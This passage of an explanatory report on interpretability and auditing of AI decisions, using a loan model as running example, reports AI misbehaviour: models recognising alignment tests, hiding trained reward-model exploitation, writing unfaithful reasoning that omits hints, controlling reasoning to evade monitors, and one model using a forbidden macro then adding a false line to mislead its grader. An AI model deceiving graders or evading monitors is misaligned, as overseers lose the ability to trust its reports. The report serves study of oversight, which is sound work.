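The last weights then compare the sum with every possible answer c. Leaving aside that the network gives some frequencies more influence than others, the score for c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the five values of k

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so each angle is a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1. The table shows this calculation for 100 + 50.

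| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The row for 45 shows why the network needs several circles. At frequency 14 alone, 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but the other frequencies lower its score.

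Nanda, Chan and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. When they rewrote the network's first layer of weights as a mixture of waves, a handful of frequencies made up nearly all of it. About 85 percent of the neurons followed a simple formula built from waves of a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's calculation made its answers much worse, while removing the other 51 made them better. This last test is the most convincing, because removing a pattern that was only a by-product of training would not have had these effects.

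Even this account was incomplete, because the researchers showed that the neurons in effect multiply sines and cosines, but not how a layer that can only add and replace negative values with zero does so. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues explained the layer as approximating an integral with many small terms. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that modest changes to the architecture lead to a network that gives the same answers by a different method. Nobody could tell the two networks apart from their answers alone, so the weights contain information that a list of correct outputs does not.

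So complete information can lead to understanding, and the third step of the argument is false as a general rule. It is less clear how far the modular addition result applies to a lender's model. The network had only a couple of hundred thousand weights and a single task, which mathematicians already understood thoroughly. A computer could also have tried all 12,769 questions in a moment, so the weights were needed only to find out how the network produced its answers. With a large model, nobody can try every input, and nobody knows in advance what the algorithm should look like.

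### Splitting the weights into parts

Researchers who moved on to language models mostly studied activations rather than weights. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a long list. Bricken and colleagues used one to extract many interpretable features from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and many people hoped the method would work at any size. That hope had faded by 2024 and 2025, as Astral Codex Ten recounts in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams got different lists of features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely religious text, and sometimes to text with no connection to religion. Autoencoders can also get respectable scores on the usual measures when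 the network's weights are random, which suggests that part of what they find comes from the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

Parameter decomposition goes back to the weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). The aim is to write a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, each of which does one job. A small example shows the idea. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these four weights:

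| | from input 1 | from input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| to output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| to output 2 | 1 | 2 |

The four weights, 2, 1, 1 and 2, mean little individually, but the layer is the sum of two parts. One adds the inputs and sends 1.5 times the total to both outputs. The other subtracts input 2 from input 1 and sends half the difference to output 1 and the negative of that half to output 2. Inputs of 3 and 3 give outputs of 9 and 9, entirely from the adding part, while inputs of 3 and −3 give outputs of 3 and −3, entirely from the subtracting part. When most input pairs are either equal or opposite, these two parts describe the layer better than the four weights do.

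There are endless ways to split the same four numbers, so the method needs a rule for choosing. Braun and colleagues look for parts that add up exactly to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. They tested this on small networks where they already knew the right answer. One network stored five features in two numbers, much like the dogs and apples above, and the method recovered a separate part for each feature.

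The original version needed a lot of memory because every part was as large as the whole network, and its results depended heavily on how the researchers tuned it. Some of the team then moved to Goodfire and published *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025). This version splits each layer separately into parts of the simplest possible kind, like the two in the example, and learns to predict which of them matter for a given input. It then turns down the parts it predicts don't matter by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. This is a demanding check because the random amounts can reveal a part that was wrongly judged unimportant. In November 2025 Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the method to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, and found parts that corresponded to ideas such as golf and basketball.

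Finding the part for golf falls far short of explaining a decision. The experiments on GPT-2 small found some meaningful parts but didn't fully explain the model, which is hundreds of times smaller than many open-weight models now in use. A person must also still look at each part and decide what it does. For this report's question, the method has one advantage over sparse autoencoders because its parts must add up to the published weights. An auditor can therefore check that nothing has been left out, even if some parts remain unexplained.

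### Training a network to be readable

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training models in which almost all the weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes these small language models, which were trained on Python code. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron in these models takes input from a few others instead of the thousands it might in an ordinary network, which leaves much less room to mix unrelated concepts and far fewer connections for a person to follow.

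The researchers then gave the models simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit that remained, one neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text, and the model then outputs the matching mark. This circuit could still do the task after the researchers deleted the rest of the network, and the full network failed without the circuit's few connections. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

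This is probably the closest anyone has come to a language model whose weights can be read like a program, although only for very simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method also has to be used from the start of training, so it would help a lender that wanted to build a small, readable model but does little for an applicant who has received the weights of an ordinary one. The researchers had some preliminary results in explaining an existing ordinary model by linking a sparse model to it.

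### Whether neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that superposition was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, had helped make superposition a central idea in the field. He claimed that most neurons in modern language models have one main function, and that researchers had missed this because they had poor tools and looked for the wrong kind of concept.

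His best example is one usually cited for the opposite view, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at it again and concluded that it detects a V shape. Other images could have contradicted this explanation, but the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables and not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A revision of the essay on 30 October, reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

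For other neurons, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches during training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the essay at length, describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, in a large language model, responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

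Cammarata's headline figure comes from what he calls a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in the loan model is either off or positive, but one in Qwen3-32B can also be negative, and it may respond to one thing when positive and another when negative. The audit therefore treats each side, or pole, separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights and has promised a technical companion paper.

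The 90 percent measures something different from an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, although many readers compared the two. The earlier figure comes from a 2023 project at OpenAI, on which Cammarata also worked. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and a model then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to different texts. The predictions reached a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real activations for only 1.7 percent of the neurons. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to explaining about half of the variation. A neuron could easily have one main job and still fail that test, for example because the explanation was badly worded or missed the offshoots. The new audit also counts poles rather than whole neurons, so a neuron with two unrelated sides counts as two clean units.

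A fairer comparison comes from Cammarata, who went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. The sample's margin of error is only about four percentage points. The judging is less certain, because a person or an AI model that tries hard enough can find a theme in almost any list. Dean Ball's sympathetic essay in Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, unintentionally illustrates this with a made-up neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, insulin and several other things, all of which Ball then reveals are manufactured or grown in Italy. Such a theme is useful only if it predicts which new inputs will and won't activate the neuron, and an audit needs to report how often those predictions succeed.

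Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised a version of this objection. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, was among the researchers who thought the essay was fine but not historic. Mowshowitz took a position between the enthusiasts and the sceptics, seeing the essay as real news about how language models form but not as a sign that anyone was about to solve interpretability.

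Some older evidence supports Cammarata. Robohub's *Peering into neural networks* describes an MIT experiment, also involving David Bau, on networks that recognise scenes. Random combinations of neurons picked out roughly 80 percent fewer visual concepts than single neurons did. If networks spread their concepts evenly over many neurons, single neurons should have had no such advantage. So neurons are probably more meaningful than researchers came to believe around 2022, though how much more depends on a standard that nobody has agreed on.

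Nanda's other objection matters more for explaining a decision. He points out that a neuron with a clear meaning can do something quite different in combination with others. In the loan model, when a and b both equal 1, the neuron h has a clear meaning, the total of income and debt. But with c = −2 the model refuses anyone whose total reaches £5,000, and with c = 2 it approves everybody. Knowing what the neuron measures therefore isn't enough to know how the model uses the measurement. In a large network, that depends on thousands of other neurons and on attention, which isn't made of neurons.

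Cammarata answers that understanding builds up. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so the last parts of the map should be easier than the first. He also now thinks of a neuron less as a detector and more as a gate that lets some information through and holds other information back. That may be right, but he further suggests that studying a network's own neurons directly might be most of what researchers need, which he labels highly speculative. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 percent of the poles remain unexplained, an auditor would not know whether a decision depended on those 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

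### Two research teams change their aims

The two best-known industrial teams in the field have stopped treating a full account of a network as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, and that the field's real successes had come from very incomplete understanding. Nanda had done this kind of research himself, having led the work on modular addition.

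Their main example of wasted effort was their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They improved the autoencoders by the usual technical measures but couldn't say what the improvements were good for. They also tested a practical prediction, that classifiers built on interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly proved false. Autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. They cite work by Anthropic as an example of what partial understanding can do. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests, and researchers suspected that it had recognised the tests. Without having to understand the whole network, they found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8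 percent.

The DeepMind team didn't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time, and some of its members thought the field should do more of it. One reader objected that people can rarely predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had pursued only work that would be useful within ten years. The team replied to criticism of this kind that basic science may well produce the biggest advances, but that the field already had plenty of people who preferred it.

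Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Much of its reasoning concerns urgency. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's words may miss problems, and the company increasingly has to investigate why a model did something it shouldn't have. The team has found other approaches more tractable, including tools that translate a model's activations into text.

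Neither decision shows that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Both teams gave some reasons for doubting the goal could be reached and others for putting more urgent work first. Cammarata's essay came out between the two announcements, and Anthropic's team still went ahead with its change seven weeks later. That suggests the team did not expect his findings to make a complete account possible soon, although his companion paper could still change people's minds.

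The argument at the start of this section is therefore wrong in principle but still a fair description of what someone who holds the weights of a large model can do today. No published method turns the weights of such a model into a rule that a refused applicant could read. An expert can make more progress on a narrow question, such as whether the model represents an applicant's sex and whether removing that information changes its decisions, because that only requires finding one thing and testing its effect. Failing to find something is much weaker evidence than finding it, since the expert may have looked in the wrong place. Theory also shows that a developer can plant some behaviours that nobody could feasibly find by inspecting the weights.

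## Tracing how one output was produced

A lender that uses a neural network to assess loan applications applies the same weights to every applicant, so the weights alone can't show why it refused a particular one. The activations differ between applicants, so anyone explaining a refusal has to examine the ones from that applicant's run.

For the loan model, this takes a line of arithmetic. With the weights (1, 1, −2), our applicant has an h of 3 and a score of −5, which is 6 points below everybody's starting score of 1. Each unit of income or debt lowers the score by 2 points, so income accounts for 2 of the 6 points and debt for 4. The same weights give somebody with an income of 3 and no debt the same h and score, but income accounts for all 6 points.

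Even here, contributions can be misleading. Debt lowered our applicant's score more than income did, but the model would have refused them even without the debt, because an income of 1 with no debt scores −1. To find out what would have changed the answer, one has to change something and run the model again. Researchers who trace language models calculate contributions and then check them by interfering with the model.

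### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active on one prompt, with arrows for how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. They build it as follows:

1. They train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the original's neurons using features that people can interpret more easily. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
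2. They run the prompt through the original model. Wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's, they add a correction called an error node, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention pattern, which determines the earlier words the model draws on at each point, and hold it fixed.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, much like the points for income and debt above.
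4. They remove everything that made little difference. They label the remaining features by looking at other texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph had one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the model was almost certainly using the state as an intermediate step.

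### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to correctly answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The estimate is too rough to give the answer alone, and many numbers end in 5, but 95 is the one closest to 92.

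The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text, while the training procedure separately shaped how it adds, without anyone describing that method to it.

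The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text with no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label is right, since that particular mistake would have been unlikely if the label were wrong.

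The graph is weaker evidence that the model did not carry the 1, because some of the computation happens in the error nodes, where a third method could go unnoticed. Still, if a bank's chatbot refuses a loan, the bank shouldn't treat the chatbot's later explanation as a record of how it decided. The explanation may just resemble the reasons people usually give for refusing loans.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they believe that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An auditor who has to explain one refusal can't move on to another prompt when a graph makes no sense, as a researcher can. Because the method copies the attention pattern, it also can't explain why the model drew on one part of a document and ignored another, which might be the main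 question for a loan application.

### Turning activations into sentences

Attribution graphs take practice to read. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims first at a complete account of a network, and it has been developing tools whose output is ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation (here the whole list of numbers at one point in the network) and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original numbers.

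The researchers train the two copies together. First, both practise on summaries written by another Claude model, so that the verbalizer starts out writing readable English. Then the verbalizer describes activations from a large collection of texts, and the training procedure rewards it when the reconstructor gets close to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The measure of success is

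fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

where both errors are averages of squared differences. A pair that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect pair scores 1. After practising on the summaries, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4, and by the end of training they scored 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their cases uses the verbalizer to help explain a single puzzling output. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model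 was reading the question, and it outweighed the tool's result. The two findings together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the methods tend to go wrong in different ways.

The researchers also ran an audit with a known answer. The audited model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool, and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

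That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. When the tool was trained on a later layer, its output mentioned some of the biases but never reward models. Agents that could search the model's early training documents found the invented study almost immediately, and adding the new tool didn't improve their results.

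### How a false description can score well

In the loan model, a description can be false even if the activation can be reconstructed from it perfectly. Our applicant earns £10,000 and owes £20,000, which gives an activation of h = 3. Suppose a verbalizer describes this activation as "someone who earns £30,000 and owes nothing". A reconstructor with access to the weights would still recover exactly 3. Training compares only the original and reconstructed activations, so it would not penalize the mistake.

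Real descriptions contain many such mistakes. The tool's description of activations from a rhyme about a rabbit included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the rhyme. Another description, for a passage about Korean historical records, referred to a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A wrong detail can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right general subject. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions were right about general topics roughly 64 percent of the time but about specific quotes or numbers only 24 percent. So if a description mentions an applicant's missed payment in March, the general subject of finances deserves some trust, but the specific detail deserves very little until somebody checks the file.

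Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words, since these proved more likely to be true. But they could measure this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody knows the error rate for claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are the claims an applicant would care about.

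The two copies could also develop a private code, in which "jacket" might stand for a rhyme. In early experiments that skipped the practice summaries, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as their scores rose. The researchers looked for a subtler code in the finished tool by paraphrasing its descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

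A description may also be true of an activation that had no effect on the answer. The researchers tested for this by editing descriptions. At the end of the rhyme's first line, the tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations as it ran. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something the model was using, though perhaps not all of it.

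### The model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model in the 36 + 59 example wrote its schoolbook account after it had answered. Each word of a chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next word, so the text can influence the answer. It is also the easiest evidence to examine, since reading it requires no access to the weights.

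Researchers assess a model's written reasoning for faithfulness and monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. Reasoning that leaves out a great deal can still be monitorable if it lets the reader detect that fact.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning didn't match how it had reached its answer. They gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it had no evident way of calculating, and the user said they had got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (it is about 0.755) and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards, using the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 to arrive at 0.8. When the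 researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning led to the new one. The graph didn't show why the model had relied on the suggestion, because that depended on attention.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simpler way to measure such omissions, which Anthropic researchers used in an April 2025 study. They gave models test questions with hints about the answer, then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint in cases where it had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, in 39 percent. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

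In a loan application, the hint might be a branch manager's note that reads "I'd turn this one down". If the lender's model behaved like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its reasoning would cover the applicant's income and debt but omit the note in three out of four cases where the note changed the outcome.

These percentages may overstate how unfaithful the reasoning was. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the steps a model writes down without the model ever naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. An applicant would still want to know about the manager's note, so the stricter hint test is better for that purpose.

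### Newer models are harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but by September it was reporting a decline. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks where a second model reads the written reasoning and answers a question about what the first model did. The monitor did worse with GPT-6 Astra at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because GPT-6 Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing.

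On some tasks, the gap remained even when the two models wrote equally long reasoning. In one set of health questions, the testers added a patient's opinion, which shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Its final answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than its predecessor's did, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed those acknowledgments.

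GPT-6 Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI told the models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, GPT-6 Astra followed the rules 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. When GPT-6 Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, it answered correctly, but its written reasoning was about sunlight on a wooden desk and contained nothing about how it reached the answer.

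OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that most of the worrying results came from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI saw no sign that the model could conceal reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required it to reason in writing. If so, written reasoning should remain more informative about long problems than about quick ones. That doesn't help a loan applicant much, because a capable model may not need to write anything to compare an income with a debt.

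Other developers and testers have also found signs that models may be getting harder to monitor. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect monitoring to become more difficult. In OpenAI's experiments, models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The UK's AI Security Institute also concluded from its own tests that several of the properties that make these systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*,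 2026).

Reading a model's written reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes a simulation by the institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI, which published the figures, did not state how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse. In OpenAI's own broader tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Plausibly, reasoning sometimes exposes a violation and sometimes supplies an excuse for it. An auditor should probably judge the actions before reading the model's justification.

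Activations can reveal information that a model's written reasoning leaves out. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of its activations that characterized the line as a trick to mislead one. The code already contained the false statement, so the descriptions mainly added evidence about intent.

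### What a trace requires

Attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders both require access to the model's internals, which anyone can get for an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained verbalizers and reconstructors for a few such models, including Google's Gemma-3-27B. For a closed model, only the developer and people it gives access to the internals can use these methods.

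Someone who has the weights must still train the replacement model, or the verbalizer and reconstructor, for that particular network. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training the verbalizer and reconstructor took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and describing every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor with a long loan file would have to choose which passages to examine and might choose the wrong ones.

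The auditor also needs the complete, exact input, including any hidden instructions from the lender, because a different instruction can change the activations from that point on. If the lender also kept the model's output, the auditor can feed the recorded words back in and examine the activations behind each one, without having the model generate new ones.

Lastly, the rerun has to behave like the original run, and small differences can prevent this. In an Anthropic experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a separate instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42. But the result changed with small details of the prompt and with how the software and hardware rounded numbers during the computation, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's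 public interface. A borderline loan decision could be just as sensitive to such details. If the auditor's rerun approves an applicant whom the lender refused, its activations explain an approval rather than the refusal, and the auditor has to find out what differed between the runs before tracing anything.

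## Testing the model and predicting how it behaves in use

Anyone who can rerun the lender's model on one applicant's figures can also run it on thousands of other applicants, real or invented, and see what it decides. Programmers call this dynamic testing. It doesn't require understanding the weights, and it bears directly on the second half of the 2016 objection, that a program may not behave in use as its programmers expect. The Government Office for Science itself ranked this kind of evidence above a study of the algorithm alone. But a test only shows how the model treats the inputs someone thought to try.

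### Black-box and white-box testing

A black-box tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. Suppose the lender uses the weights (1, 1, −2) and lets outsiders only submit applications. A tester submits applications for people with no income and finds that the model approves a debt of £4,000 and refuses one of £6,000. By testing the midpoint of the remaining gap each time, the tester can find the cut-off to within a pound in 11 more applications. That cut-off applies only to people with no income, so the tester would have to search again for every other income.

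A white-box tester can also look inside the model. The loan model's weights show that only the total of income and debt matters and that the cut-off is £5,000, so one application on each side is enough to confirm it. Nobody can read a cut-off from the weights of a large network, but the weights still make testing more efficient. Training uses calculus to work out how to change each weight to raise the score. A tester can use the same calculation to work out how to change the input, and so search for failures where they are most likely.

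Access to the model also lets a tester read the probability of each word it could write next. Suppose a language model has a 2 percent chance of writing "refuse" when it reads a certain loan file. A tester who can read the probabilities would see this in one run, but one who sees only the finished text would need about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one refusal. Asking the model for the probability is not a reliable substitute, because the figure it states in its text may not match the one it computed, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*

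### The case for downloadable weights

Michaelov and colleagues concluded that researchers can use a closed model to show that some model can do something, since one success proves it. Measuring how a model generally behaves is harder with a closed model, because the provider may change or withdraw it. Two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers compared in 2023 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that work. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as somebody keeps it, so other people can repeat a test on it, vary the wording or look for a mistake in the original method.

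A downloaded model can also be tested apart from the product around it. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot is testing the model together with its hidden instructions, filters, web search and method of choosing words. If the chatbot turns down a loan applicant, the tester can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible. Michaelov and colleagues note that a tester who has the weights can run the model on its own and see whether the answer changes.

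*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, makes a broader case for open weights. It argues that they let regulators, universities and civil society groups, not just evaluators chosen by the company, compare a developer's claims with what the model does and attack it with the tools real attackers would use. Z.AI releases open-weight models and so has an interest in this argument, but the framework also describes the drawbacks. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data are harmless. People who download a model may also use it in a hospital, a bank or a private project, where its developer cannot see how it behaves or make them install a correction.

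Open weights help most in testing claims about the published model. If a lender downloads a model and trains it further on its own loan files, tests of the original may no longer apply. A refused applicant who wanted to test the lender's version would need a copy of it and enough computing power to run it.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Nobody can test a model in every situation, even with full access to it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this and describes evaluations as proxies for a model's general behaviour. Statistics can show how strong a conclusion a sample of tests supports, as long as the tests are independent and resemble the cases the model will handle in use.

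If a model fails on a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If a model failed 0.1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians say that 3,000 tests without a failure support a rate below about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. For any n tests without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

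| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 3,000 tests | Expected failures in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically zero | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 41% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 74% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 97% | 10 |

The test result, with no failures, rules out a model that fails once in a hundred cases. But the model could still make about 1,000 wrong decisions if the lender handles a million applications. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the lender would need about three million tests without a failure. Someone would also have to determine the right answer for each test, which often costs far more than running the model.

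Many real sets of tests don't meet the two conditions. If a tester submits the same application 3,000 times and changes only the name, the tester learns a lot about how the model treats names and little about anything else. If the lender corrects the model after each failure and then repeats the same tests, a final run with no failures mostly shows that the lender corrected those failures.

A change in the mix of applicants can do more damage. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 5 percent of self-employed people and makes no other mistakes. If 15 of the 3,000 test applicants are self-employed, the model has a 46 percent chance of passing every test. The lender then launches a small-business loan, and half of the lender's applicants are now self-employed. The failure rate becomes 2.5 percent, or 25,000 in a million. That is 25 times the limit calculated from the tests, which applied only to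 the earlier mix of applicants.

### Equal on the test, different in use

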